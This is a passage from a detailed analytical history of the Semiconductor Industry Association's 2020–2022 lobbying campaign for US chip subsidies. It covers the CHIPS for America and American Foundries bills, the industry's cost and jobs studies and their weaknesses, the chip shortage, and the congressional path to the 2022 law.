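# The Semiconductor Industry Association's campaign for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

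## The chip industry, its trade association and the first bills, 2020

The CHIPS and Science Act is a US law of August 2022 that provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry and created a separate tax credit for companies that build chip factories in the country. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the Washington trade group of US chip companies, had campaigned for such support since the spring of 2020. Two bills reached the Senate within a month of each other that summer. By January 1, 2021, Congress had authorized factory incentives and chip research programmes but had not yet funded them.

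### Chips and the companies that make them

A semiconductor, or chip, is a device usually smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data, according to *Semiconductors* (2020), a Congressional Research Service background report for Congress. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The industry calls each generation of chipmaking technology a node and names it in nanometres; a smaller number means a more advanced chip. Building a state-of-the-art fab and running it for ten years costs $10 billion to $40 billion, according to *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), a study that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) produced with the Boston Consulting Group.

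Micron and Texas Instruments make the chips they design in their own factories, or fabs. Many other chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, are fabless and pay foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs, to produce theirs. The largest foundry company is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The fabless model dates from the 1980s and helped concentrate production in East Asia. Varas and colleagues estimated that dedicated foundries had 38% of world capacity. They put only 7% of that foundry capacity in the United States, compared with 14% of the capacity of companies that make their own designs.

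The same study put the US share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 37% in 1990 and 12% in 2020, counting every fab on US soil, whoever owns it. The Congressional Research Service gives similar figures, around 40% in 1990 and 11% in 2019. The share fell because US capacity grew more slowly than world capacity, not because of a wave of closures. Over the three decades, US capacity grew by about 7% a year, or roughly eightfold in total, while world capacity grew by about 11% a year, or more than twentyfold.

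Most of the decline had also happened by 2010. The US share of chip manufacturing dropped to 19% in 2000 and 13% in 2010, then lost only about one percentage point in the decade before the campaign. SIA itself described the country's manufacturing footprint as "stable" in its June 2020 white paper, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Industrial Base*. American companies still took 45% to 50% of world chip sales, because a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes counts as an American sale.

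SIA's leaders blamed the low share on foreign governments. Keith Jackson, who chaired SIA that year and ran the chipmaker ON Semiconductor, attributed it largely to "heavy subsidies from competing governments" in *Semiconductors are the engine of the global economy* (2020). Varas and colleagues also gave subsidies a large role, but they cited the rise of the fabless model too, which many of SIA's own members had chosen.

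### Whom SIA represents

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was founded in 1977. In June 2020 it represented 95% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms, according to its *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020). John Neuffer, its president and chief executive, led it throughout the campaign. Most board members are chief executives of member companies, and one of them serves as chair. A recent SIA list shows directors from Micron and Texas Instruments, which run chip factories, and from Nvidia and Qualcomm, which do not.

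These companies do not gain equally from a factory subsidy. A company with its own fabs receives money in proportion to what it builds. A fabless company receives nothing directly, while a competitor may receive a great deal, but it can still benefit from research money and a wider choice of foundries. This difference showed later in the campaign, when the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022) pressed Congress to extend a proposed manufacturing tax credit to chip design.

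Foreign foundries, by contrast, wanted any subsidy to be open to them, which meant American manufacturers would have to share a limited sum. eeNews Europe's *Chip companies create lobby group for US federal funds* reported that TSMC and Samsung joined the Semiconductors in America Coalition, the 2021 lobbying alliance on SIA's side of the argument.

SEMI, a separate association, represents the wider supply chain, including the companies that sell machines to fabs. Those companies profit whenever anyone equips a fab, so a tax credit open to every buyer suits them. SEMI (2020) described itself as a long-standing advocate of such a credit.

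### Where the proposal came from

In May 2020 TSMC announced that it would build a $12 billion fab in Arizona to make 5-nanometre chips. Keith Krach, then Under Secretary of State for economic affairs, had helped negotiate the deal and later claimed a large part in the legislation too. In an interview for Patterson's *Architect of CHIPS Act Speaks on Its Impact* (2022), Krach recalled that the two sides reached agreement in two weeks. He said US officials promised to do their best to help cover TSMC's extra costs but could guarantee nothing, because "this will take an act of Congress". Krach called TSMC the "crucial catalyst" for the bill.

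TSMC's public position at the time fits this account. Mark Liu, whom Fortune (2021) describes as its chief executive, told reporters in June 2020 that he hoped federal and state governments would "make up TSMC's running costs difference between the United States and Taiwan".

SIA had a plan of its own within about two weeks of TSMC's announcement. *Semiconductor Industry to Lobby for Billions to Boost U.S. Manufacturing* (2020), a notice from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the Wall Street Journal's report on the plan under 31 May. SIA wanted $37 billion. ETCentric's *Semiconductor Trade Group Seeks Major Federal Investment* divides this into $5 billion towards a new fab that the government would develop with a private company, $15 billion in block grants for states to attract chip factories, and $17 billion for research. Intel's chief executive, Bob Swan, had offered to build and operate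 such a fab with the Pentagon. Some critics objected that the plan would benefit only the big companies. Neuffer conceded that it had "a big number" but argued that "the cost of inaction would be far bigger".

SIA would have had to work very fast to prepare all this after the Arizona announcement. SEMI, by the same account, had already lobbied for months for a tax credit on machinery, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, was drafting a bill that resembled parts of SIA's plan. Krach may still be right about what prompted Congress to act, but this evidence makes "architect" too strong a word. Probably the industry was already preparing its requests and the TSMC deal made them more urgent, because the administration had made a promise that only Congress could keep.

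### The CHIPS for America Act

Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act on 10 June 2020. Representatives Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, introduced the House version the next day. China figured prominently in their arguments for the bill. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors*, McCaul warned that the Chinese Communist Party "aims to dominate the entire semiconductor supply chain". Warner said American complacency had let competitors catch up.

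The tax credit was potentially the largest benefit for manufacturers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020) would have let a company subtract from its tax bill 40% of what it spent on fab construction and chipmaking equipment up to the end of 2024. The rate would then have fallen to 30% in 2025, 20% in 2026 and zero afterwards. A company that spent $10 billion on a fab before 2025 would have received $4 billion. The credit was refundable, so a company that owed less than $4 billion in tax would have received the difference in cash. The bill set no ceiling on the credit's total cost.

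The other measures needed both an authorization and an appropriation from Congress. An authorization creates a federal programme and may set a sum for it. An appropriation, normally made in a separate act, supplies the money, and without one the programme has nothing to spend.

The bill created a trust fund of up to $10 billion for factory grants. The Treasury would fill it with an amount equal to the revenue from tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which the Trump administration had used against Chinese goods. The $10 billion limit applied to yearly transfers and to the balance at any one time, so the Treasury could have refilled the fund as the Commerce Department spent it, but the department could spend only what an appropriations act released.

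The grants would have gone to state and local governments that had offered a chip company an incentive to build, and each grant had to be worth at least as much as the local offer. The department would take back the whole grant if the company had not finished the factory within five years, or if it did joint research or licensed technology in a sensitive field with the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The second condition was an early form of the guardrails, the limits on dealings with China that were later disputed.

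For research the bill authorized $15 billion:

- $5 billion for an institute on advanced packaging, the work of assembling and connecting finished chips;
- $3 billion for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and government agencies would develop prototypes together;
- $3 billion for basic research at the National Science Foundation;
- $2 billion for basic research at the Department of Energy;
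- $2 billion for the Electronics Resurgence Initiative of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The bill would have given a further $250 million over five years to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It also authorized $750 million for a fund to secure chip supply chains jointly with allied governments. The State Department could use the fund only after reaching an agreement with those governments.

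These sums total $26 billion, excluding the tax credit. Press reports such as ITPro's *Lawmakers propose $22.8B in semiconductor funding* gave a lower figure, which appears to leave out the technology centre and the measurement agency's programme.

SIA applauded the bill on the day the senators introduced it. Jackson repeated that foreign government investment had left the United States with 12% of world capacity, and Neuffer said the country "must get in the game". Neuffer also urged Congress to "strengthen the bill", so SIA was treating it as a starting point.

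### The American Foundries Act

Cotton announced a second bill, the American Foundries Act, on 26 June and introduced it on 1 July. Its cosponsors included Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate's Democratic minority leader. The bill would have authorized $25 billion and contained no tax credit. According to Bill Sponsor's *American Foundries Act of 2020* (2020), $15 billion would have gone to states as grants for chip factories and research facilities, up to $3 billion per state. Another $5 billion would have helped to build factories able to make secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies, and the last $5 billion was for research.

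A state had to show that a chip company wanted to build there, that private money was available and that the state was contributing its own incentives. It could not use the grant to lure existing jobs from another state. The restrictions on China were broader than in the June bill. They shut out any company owned, controlled or influenced by the Chinese government, and they required the Commerce Department to recover money from a recipient that increased its sensitive research, licensing or investment with such companies.

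SIA also welcomed this bill. In a statement published in Semiconductor Digest, Neuffer said the country "cannot afford to cede more ground" and again asked Congress to strengthen the bill.

The two bills matched different parts of what the industry had requested. Cotton's included the $15 billion for states and the $5 billion for special fabs that SIA had proposed in May, but less than a third of the research money. Cornyn and Warner's came close to SIA's figure for research and added the tax credit that SEMI wanted. On 24 July Neuffer (2020) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress and asked for the more generous parts of each bill.

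| | SIA plan, May | CHIPS for America Act, June | American Foundries Act, July | SIA letter, 24 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | None in the reported breakdown | 40%, falling to zero after 2026 | None | Refundable; no rate stated |
| Factory grants | $15bn through states | Trust fund of up to $10bn | $15bn through states | $15bn |
| Fabs built with government partners | $5bn | No separate sum | $5bn | No separate sum |
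| Research | $17bn | $15bn, plus $250m for the measurement agency | $5bn | $15bn over ten years |

### The defence authorization act

In his letter, Neuffer asked Congress to put all of this into the next pandemic relief bill, which would have supplied money at once. He argued that chips ran medical devices and the networks that let people work from home. Congress took a slower route, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. Congress passes a defence authorization every year, which makes it a dependable way to pass other measures, and Cotton had planned from the start to attach the American Foundries Act to it, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Bill to Support Semiconductor Manufacturing in U.S* (2020). Parts of the chip legislation were in the pending defence bill by late July. Neuffer quoted the defence bill's statement that US leadership in semiconductors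 is "critical to the economic growth and national security of the United States", which also appears word for word in the June bill.

On 8 December the sponsors of the rival bills, Cornyn, Warner, Schumer and Cotton, introduced a combined bill, the *Creating Helpful Incentives for Producing Semiconductors for America and Foundries Act*, which died in committee (LegiScan, 2020). It offered financial assistance for fabs and equipment, a partnership with the Defense Department on secure chips, and a fund to share with allies. Congress enacted much the same measures in Title XCIX of the defence act on 1 January 2021, over President Trump's veto. Title XCIX kept the name of Cornyn and Warner's bill. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022) describes it as putting the Commerce Department in charge of the incentives.

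Title XCIX contained neither an appropriation nor the tax credit. The law therefore changed little for a company deciding where to build, because the Commerce Department could now subsidise a fab but had no money to do so. SIA acknowledged the lack of funding on the day the law was enacted. In its statement *Semiconductor Industry Applauds NDAA Enactment, Urges Full Funding for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2021), its new chair, Bob Bruggeworth of the chipmaker Qorvo, said the next step was for Washington to "fully fund" the programmes. The statement cited the September study with the Boston Consulting Group, which had modelled a $50 billion programme, but did not mention the tax credit. In June 2021, Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Crapo revived the credit as a separate bill, the FABS Act.

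## The case the association made, September 2020 to May 2021

SIA based its request for federal money mainly on three studies that it published with consultants between September 2020 and May 2021. The first, with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimated how many fabs a subsidy would bring to the United States. The second, also with BCG, examined the risks of relying on Taiwan. Oxford Economics, a British consultancy, produced the third, a forecast of jobs. A worldwide chip shortage that began in late 2020 gave SIA another argument.

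### The cost of a fab in the United States and Asia

For the September 2020 study, Varas and colleagues, a team of two BCG consultants and two SIA officials, compared the cost of a new fab in different countries. They measured total cost of ownership, which is the cost of building a fab and running it for ten years, minus government incentives. They calculated this for three typical plants. One makes 5-nanometre logic chips, the processors in phones and data centres. Another makes flash memory, and the third makes analog chips, which manage power in products such as electric cars. The logic and memory plants each cost about $20 billion to build and equip, and the analog plant about $5 billion.

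A US fab cost roughly 25–30% more than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and up to 50% more than one in China. Government incentives accounted for 40–70% of the gap, and wages, utilities and construction accounted for the rest. BCG estimated that incentives covered 10–15% of a fab's ten-year cost in the United States, 25–30% in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, and 30–40% in China. Labour for building and running a fab cost 40% more in the United States than in Taiwan or Singapore.

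A subsidy could offset these higher costs for one generation of fabs, but the next generation would face them again. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, judged that Congress would probably have to spend more to keep leading-edge fabs in the United States.

SIA's claim that foreign incentives caused most of the cost gap for advanced fabs rests largely on BCG's own figures, because independent evidence is limited. For China, Varas and colleagues could cite OECD research that found large amounts of cheap credit and state equity on top of ordinary incentives. Their estimates for Taiwan and South Korea, the main competitors for advanced fabs, are harder to check. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supported the subsidies but wanted further study and more transparency on what East Asia's democracies give their chipmakers.

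### How the model turned subsidies into fabs

Varas and colleagues expected the world's chipmaking capacity to grow by 56% between 2020 and 2030. Companies had already planned or started about half of the new capacity, and only 6% of that half was in the United States. In their model, the country would also get 6% of the other half without a new programme.

The team then ranked countries by cost for each type of chip. They assumed that the United States did not have to match Asian costs, because it had skilled engineers, existing chip clusters and strong intellectual property protection. Companies would choose the United States once its extra cost fell from 25–30% to 5–10%. A federal fund would pay for the reduction, and the size of the fund would limit the number of fabs.

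By the study's figures, a logic fab that costs $25 billion over ten years in the United States, after existing incentives, would cost about $19.5 billion in Taiwan or South Korea. The government would have to pay $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion to bring the US cost to within 5–10% of that.

| | No new programme | $20bn programme | $50bn programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US fabs, 2020–2030 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
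| Extra fabs due to the programme | – | 5 | 10 |
| Subsidy per extra fab | – | $4bn | $5bn |
| US share of capacity not yet planned in 2020 | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| US share of world capacity in 2030 | 10% | 12% | 13–14% |

The $50 billion programme works out at $5 billion for each of ten extra fabs. The first $20 billion would add five fabs at $4 billion each, and the next $30 billion would add five more at $6 billion each. CSET proposed spending at least $23 billion on four leading-edge fabs, or nearly $6 billion each, so the size of SIA's figure was at least plausible.

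Even the larger programme, at $50 billion, would have raised the US share of world capacity only slightly, from 12% to 13% or 14% in ten years. That was three or four percentage points more than with no programme, but far below the 37% of 1990. Another estimate in the study implies that the share would have stayed at about 12%, because Varas and colleagues expected the $50 billion to expand US capacity by 57%, almost exactly the growth they forecast for the world.

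The result also depends on who receives the money. Varas and colleagues explained in a footnote that, in their model, subsidies go only to capacity that companies would not otherwise have built in the United States. A real government cannot easily identify such capacity, because every applicant has a reason to say it would otherwise build abroad. TSMC, for instance, announced its Arizona fab before any subsidy existed, though it hoped for one. If the government divided $50 billion equally among all 19 fabs, each would receive about $2.6 billion, too little for the logic fab in the example above. The study's only practical suggestion was that the government might restrict the money to certain advanced-technology fabs.

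The study projected 19 new fabs under the $50 billion programme, the same number it counted as built in the United States between 2010 and 2020 without any such programme. The earlier fabs were smaller, with an average capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month, compared with about 75,000 in the model. Together they equalled about ten of the model's fabs, so the programme would have roughly doubled the previous decade's pace of expansion.

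SIA did not make these distinctions in its publicity. In its press release on the study, which EDACafe republished, SIA wrote that $20 billion to $50 billion in grants and tax relief would "create as many as 19 fabs" and up to 70,000 jobs. According to the study, companies would build nine of those fabs even without the incentives.

The evidence for the country's other attractions was weak, because it came from only six SIA member companies, and companies like them stood to receive the subsidy. The six rated countries as places to build a fab, and gave the United States high ratings for talent, existing sites and protection of intellectual property, but low ratings for labour costs and incentives. If companies wanted full cost parity despite those strengths, the logic fab in the example would need $5.5 billion, and the same fund would pay for fewer fabs.

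### Dependence on Taiwan

In February 2021 President Biden ordered a review of American supply chains. SIA responded in April with a filing to the Commerce Department and a second BCG study. The study, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas, Varadarajan et al., 2021), reported that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 8%.

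They also estimated the cost of losing Taiwan's foundries for a year, which they called an "extreme hypothetical scenario". The foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue, and makers of phones, computers, cars and other devices that use chips would lose $490 billion. If the loss were permanent, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the foundries. Memory-chip prices had already tripled once, after an earthquake closed Taiwan's main chipmaking park for six days in 1999.

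The 92% applies only to chips below 10 nanometres, which made up 2% of world capacity, while the $490 billion covers all of Taiwan's foundries, including those that make older chips. The $490 billion is also a measure of lost sales, some of which customers might have only postponed.

The 92% figure depends heavily on the cutoff for chip size. In the 2020 study, SIA and BCG counted capacity at "10 nanometers or below", which gave Taiwan 47% and the United States 28%. In the 2021 study, they counted only capacity below 10 nanometres, and the US share fell to zero. Most of the difference probably comes from Intel, the only American company that could make 10-nanometre chips. At 10 to 22 nanometres, the United States had 43% of the world's logic capacity, more than any other country.

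Both counts can be correct, and independent sources support the narrower one. CSET put Taiwan's share of 5-nanometre capacity at about 85% and the US share at zero. The United States depended on Taiwan for the newest chips, but SIA's choice of measure made the country look weaker in advanced manufacturing than it had looked seven months earlier.

Addressing the most serious risk would also take much less than $50 billion in federal money. Varas and colleagues calculated that two or three new fabs could make enough advanced logic chips for US defence, telecoms, energy, health care and other critical systems in 2030. These fabs would need $9 billion to $10 billion from a new federal programme, and the rest of the $50 billion would go to memory, analog chips and advanced packaging. The new logic fabs would do little for companies that make phones, personal computers and cars. Such commercial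 uses account for about three-quarters of US consumption of advanced logic chips.

SIA opposed going much further. The April study estimated that if every major region built its own complete supply chain, the initial investment would be $900 billion to $1.2 trillion and chip prices would rise by 35–65%. Meeting all US demand from American fabs by 2030 would take more than $400 billion in government incentives. In its filing, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) called trying to copy the whole supply chain in one country "unrealistically expensive and unproductive". The 2020 study had said that concentrating all production for the American market at home would also create risks.

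This position made $50 billion look moderate, and it also suited SIA's members. The fabless members relied on Asian foundries, and a policy of self-sufficiency might have forced them to pay more for American production.

### The chip shortage

Car factories made the shortage visible to the public. In spring 2021, Ford expected to lose production of about 1.1 million vehicles that year, at a cost of $2.5 billion, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Auto sector urges U.S. Congress to help fund its computer chip needs*. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported.

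Falan Yinug, SIA's director of industry statistics and a co-author of the BCG studies, attributed the chip shortage largely to swings in demand during the pandemic. But in his article *Semiconductor Shortage Highlights Need to Strengthen U.S. Chip Manufacturing, Research*, he also treated the shortage as a reason to expand domestic production.

New fabs could not have ended this shortage. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) put the average construction time at 18 to 24 months, and the April 2021 study estimated that a fab takes two to four years to reach commercial production. S&P Global's *Chip shortages stick around while the world waits for more capacity* (August 2021) predicted no noticeable effect on supply before 2023.

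Many of the missing chips were also of older types. The Commerce Department asked companies about the shortage in September 2021 and received more than 150 responses. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, the worst gaps were in three groups:

- microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and medical devices, at 40 to 250 nanometres;
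- analog chips, at 40 to 800 nanometres;
- optoelectronic chips, used in sensors and switches, at 65 to 180 nanometres.

Yusuf (2022) likewise found in *Shock-Proofing the Semiconductor Supply Chain* that makers of cars and household goods lacked mature chips, not 5- or 7-nanometre ones. Of the three plants in SIA's cost comparison, only the 65-nanometre analog fab would have made similar chips.

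SIA replied by separating the immediate problem from the long-term one. In the short term, companies would get more out of existing fabs, though Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* explained that even this takes time. In November 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) told the Commerce Department that private companies were best placed to correct the near-term imbalance, and it objected to any government allocation of chips. Federal money would add capacity for the future. In a May 2021 letter to Congress, SIA's allies in the Semiconductors in America Coalition asked for that money to support all nodes, from older "legacy" ones to the leading edge, according to Electronic Design's *Apple, Google and Other Technology Giants Urge Funding for US Chip Fabs*.

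The Commerce Department's findings gave this long-term argument some support. Fabs had run at more than 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, and companies named a lack of fab capacity as the main bottleneck. But the department was itself pressing Congress for the same money, and it took its figures on fab use from an SIA report.

Its survey also found that buyers' typical stocks of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. With so little stock, a two- or three-week factory shutdown in Asia could halt an American production line. Yusuf attributed part of this weakness to companies cutting costs by holding small inventories and using few suppliers. New fabs would not solve this problem, but buyers could have reduced the risk sooner by holding more chips.

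Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the survey as proof that Congress should approve $52 billion at once. In *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, the journalist George Leopold (2022) accepted that the disruption was real but argued that the findings did not by themselves establish the need for the money. He seems right, because the shortage was good evidence for more capacity in older chips and larger reserves, but weak evidence for the advanced fabs at the centre of SIA's other arguments.

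### The forecast of jobs

Jobs became a main selling point of the 2022 law, according to Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025). SIA's main jobs estimate came from *Chipping In*, a report it published with Oxford Economics in May 2021. Oxford Economics used government statistics and a survey of SIA members in an input-output model, which follows spending from one industry to the next. The estimate included direct jobs in building, equipping and running fabs; indirect jobs at suppliers; and induced jobs, which arise when these workers spend their wages.

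Oxford Economics started from the 2020 study's estimate that a $50 billion programme would lead to ten extra fabs. It forecast an average of 185,000 temporary jobs a year from 2021 to 2026 and an extra $24.6 billion a year in national output. In a two-page summary, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) rounded the jobs figure up to "nearly 200,000".

The full study also gave a total of 1.1 million temporary jobs, which is the sum of six yearly counts, so a technician who works through the whole period is counted six times. About 531,000 of the 1.1 million were induced, and only about 235,000 were direct.

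The forecast of permanent jobs was much lower. SIA and BCG had estimated in 2020 that all 19 fabs would employ 70,000 people. Oxford Economics attributed only the 42,000 jobs in the ten extra fabs to the subsidy. This in effect corrected SIA's September press release, which had attributed up to 70,000 jobs to the incentives. The programme would cost about $1.2 million for each of the 42,000 jobs.

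To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Oxford Economics assumed that each chip job supports 5.7 others, which raised the estimate from 42,000 jobs to 280,000. By that count, the cost falls to about $180,000 per job.

These figures are based on the 2020 model's assumption that the money would go only to extra fabs. They also depend on a faster timetable than the 2020 study's, which spread construction over ten years. Oxford Economics assumed the extra fabs would be built and running at full capacity within six years, starting in 2021, when Congress had not yet provided any money.

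Input-output models also do not normally subtract the workers whom a new fab hires away from other employers, or the jobs that the same $50 billion would have supported if the government had spent it elsewhere. SIA and Oxford Economics called their forecast of industry employment conservative because it left out any growth that would have happened without the subsidy. Leaving out that growth lowers the forecast of the industry's total workforce, but it does not make the estimate of the subsidy's effect more cautious.

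A separate CSET report estimated that a nationwide expansion of chip factories could create up to 27,000 jobs in the industry, about a third fewer than the 42,000 in SIA's forecast. The estimates may differ partly because they assume different numbers of factories.

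## The push for funding in Congress, February 2021 to August 2022

The defence act of January 2021 had authorized chip subsidies without funding them, so SIA spent the next 19 months asking Congress for the money. It also wanted the investment tax credit that Congress had left out of the act. Both houses soon supported about $52 billion for chips, but they attached the money to two much larger bills and did not agree on a single bill until July 2022.

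### Letters to the president

On 11 February 2021, SIA's board wrote to President Biden, who was preparing an economic recovery plan. Executives of 20 companies signed, including fab owners such as Intel and Micron and fabless companies such as AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) requested "substantial funding" for factories and research but named no sum. It asked for the factory money as "grants and/or tax credits", and leaving that choice open probably made it easier for such different companies to sign.

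A week later SIA and 16 other business groups sent Biden a second letter, which SEMI (2021) announced on 18 February. The signers represented carmakers, medical device companies, defence contractors and manufacturers in general. According to SIA's announcement in Semiconductor Digest, they asked more specifically for full funding for the authorized programmes and an investment tax credit.

At the end of March, Biden asked Congress for $50 billion for factory incentives and research. SIA's 2020 study had modelled spending that amount on factory incentives alone. SIA nonetheless put the two figures close together in an April statement, published by Semiconductor Digest, and repeated that $50 billion in factory incentives would create as many as 19 fabs.

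### The chip buyers join

SIA and its allies launched the Semiconductors in America Coalition (SIAC) on 11 May 2021 and asked Congress for $50 billion the same day. SIA noted in its announcement in Semiconductor Digest that the Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the Endless Frontier Act the next day. The act was a research bill that could carry the chip funding.

Nine large chip buyers joined the Semiconductors in America Coalition: Amazon Web Services, Apple, AT&T, Cisco, General Electric, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Microsoft and Verizon. By late July the coalition listed 63 companies (Semiconductors in America Coalition, 2021). The other 54 made chips or supplied the industry with machines, materials, software and services. Ten of those 54 were chip companies outside SIA's core US membership, such as TSMC, Samsung and the British designer Arm.

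The buyers' support mattered because they would not receive the factory grants. A member of Congress could dismiss a subsidy request from Intel as self-interest, but it was harder to dismiss the same request from Apple or Verizon, which could say they needed a secure supply of chips. Electronic Design called the buyers "formidable allies" for the industry. The buyers also stood to benefit, since more fabs would give them more suppliers to choose from, and the government would bear part of the cost.

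Some analysts were unimpressed by the funding request. In SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers and big tech push for $50B funding for semiconductor R&D* (2021), Charles King of the research firm Pund-IT called it "a bit rich", because the companies together held about ten times as much cash as they were asking for. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research thought that companies needed better planning and larger inventories more than subsidies. King's objection shows that the companies could afford to build without a subsidy, but not that a subsidy would have no effect, because a company with plenty of cash will still build where costs are lowest.

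According to *Tech coalition pushes Congress to fund US semiconductor production* (Lazzaro, 2021), SIAC told Congress that a US fab cost 20–40% more to build and run than one overseas. In May the coalition said that government should stay out of the immediate shortage and that the money was for the longer term. But its letter of 28 July described the funding as part of a national strategy "to address the current shortage", although no new fab could open in time to do so.

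### The carmakers' request

No carmaker belonged to SIAC. SiliconANGLE reported that shortly before SIAC's launch, the United Auto Workers union and two trade groups, one for carmakers and one for parts makers, had sent Congress their own request. They supported the $50 billion but wanted part of it to go to fabs that would commit "a portion of their capacity to motor vehicle-grade chip production". Car factories were idle for lack of cheap, older chips, and fabs had little reason to favour carmakers over customers such as Apple, which bought newer, more profitable chips.

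Ten trade groups representing other buyers, in software, telecoms, construction and other sectors, had already written to Congress on 14 April to oppose such "set-asides". Their letter, which USTelecom (2021) signed, argued that reserving new capacity for one industry would leave less for everyone else and raise their prices, while shielding the favoured industry from supply and demand. The groups also saw no reason to expect fabs to stop making older chips as long as customers wanted them. SIAC also opposed set-asides and asked for funding "without carve-outs".

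The Commerce Department's survey later confirmed that the carmakers were right about which chips were missing. Their proposal to reserve capacity was more doubtful, because it would help one buyer at the expense of another unless it also led a company to build more. The Senate compromised by setting aside $2 billion for older nodes without naming an industry. The three groups that had asked for reserved capacity then joined SIA in a letter to Congress on 22 July 2021.

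SIA signed that letter with 19 other groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and North America's Building Trades Unions. They called for the Senate's $52 billion and a tax credit, according to Semiconductor Digest. The unions gave the campaign support that a group of technology companies could not supply.

### Two competitiveness bills and a separate tax credit

The Senate had already passed the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA) on 8 June 2021, by 68 votes to 32. USICA had grown out of the Endless Frontier Act and combined $52 billion for chips with research programmes, trade measures and policy towards China.

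The House did not take up the Senate's bill. On 17 November its Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, and Schumer, now the Senate majority leader, agreed to negotiate a joint version. On 1 December, 59 chief executives and other senior executives urged Congress to finish the work, in a letter that SIA publicised through Semiconductor Digest. On 4 February 2022 the House passed its own bill, the America COMPETES Act, which contained the same $52 billion. The vote was 222 to 210, with only one Republican in favour.

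Neither bill contained the investment tax credit, which was proposed separately in the FABS Act of June 2021. It offered companies a credit worth 25% of what they invested in fabs and chipmaking equipment. Companies could take the credit as a direct payment, as CSIS's *The FABS Act* explained. Wyden, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, then put a modified version into the Democrats' reconciliation package, a budget measure that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. SIA praised the move, as I-Connect007's *SIA Commends Inclusion of Modified FABS Act in Reconciliation Package* reported.

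The modified credit started at 5% and rose to 25% only if the company paid prevailing wages and employed apprentices. Congress's tax estimators expected it to cost $10.2 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supporting Semiconductor Fabrication with an Investment Tax Credit (ITC)* (2022). The package containing the credit passed the House but stalled in the Senate in December 2021, when Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, refused to support it, so SIA had to find another bill that could include the credit.

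In May 2022, the Congressional Research Service raised a more basic problem, that the credit might go to factories companies would have built anyway. Samsung had already announced a $17 billion factory in Texas, and Intel a $20 billion one in Ohio. If such projects took most of the credit, the government would give up a lot of revenue for little extra building. In its 2020 model, SIA had assumed that money went only to extra fabs, but the credit in the FABS Act was open to any qualifying fab. The service also asked whether a company should be able to claim the credit on spending that a federal grant had already covered.

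### From a large bill to a small one

Chip funding was one of the easier matters to settle because both bills included $52 billion for it. The House bill also included climate aid, help for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and new immigration rules, most of which Republicans opposed. The two houses also disagreed on tariffs and on whether the government should screen American investment in China. More than 100 members took part in the formal negotiations, which began in May 2022.

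Meanwhile, 123 executives asked for a compromise that both parties could support, in a letter that SIA endorsed in Semiconductor Digest. Raimondo and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, made the national security case in a joint letter, which the U.S. Department of Commerce reproduced in *Commerce Secretary Raimondo and Defense Secretary Austin Stress National Security Imperative*.

On 30 June Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, said there would be no competition bill while Democrats were trying to revive their separate reconciliation package. After Manchin rejected that package's climate and tax measures in mid-July, the Republican threat lost most of its force. Cornyn announced that the chip bill had a "green light" (Nellis, 2022, *Chip designers warm to US's CHIPS govt legislation*).

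Schumer had meanwhile separated the chip measures from the larger bill. The narrower version kept the $52 billion, including $39 billion in grants to chipmakers and their suppliers, and added a 25% tax credit, according to SEMI (2022). The deadlock therefore helped SIA in one respect, since it had been asking for a credit since 2020 and neither of the large bills would have provided one.

Companies also pressed Congress by threatening to build elsewhere. Intel's chief executive, Patrick Gelsinger, asked on television whether Congress wanted the investments in the United States or whether "we need to go to Europe or Asia for those". Intel had already announced the Ohio plant. Neuffer defended the company in the *Columbus Dispatch* on 7 July, citing the higher cost of US fabs.

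It is hard to know how seriously to take the threat. Intel may have announced the Ohio plant because it expected a subsidy, in which case the money did influence the decision. But an executive who intended to build there anyway would also have had good reason to make the threat.

### Fabless companies and the tax credit

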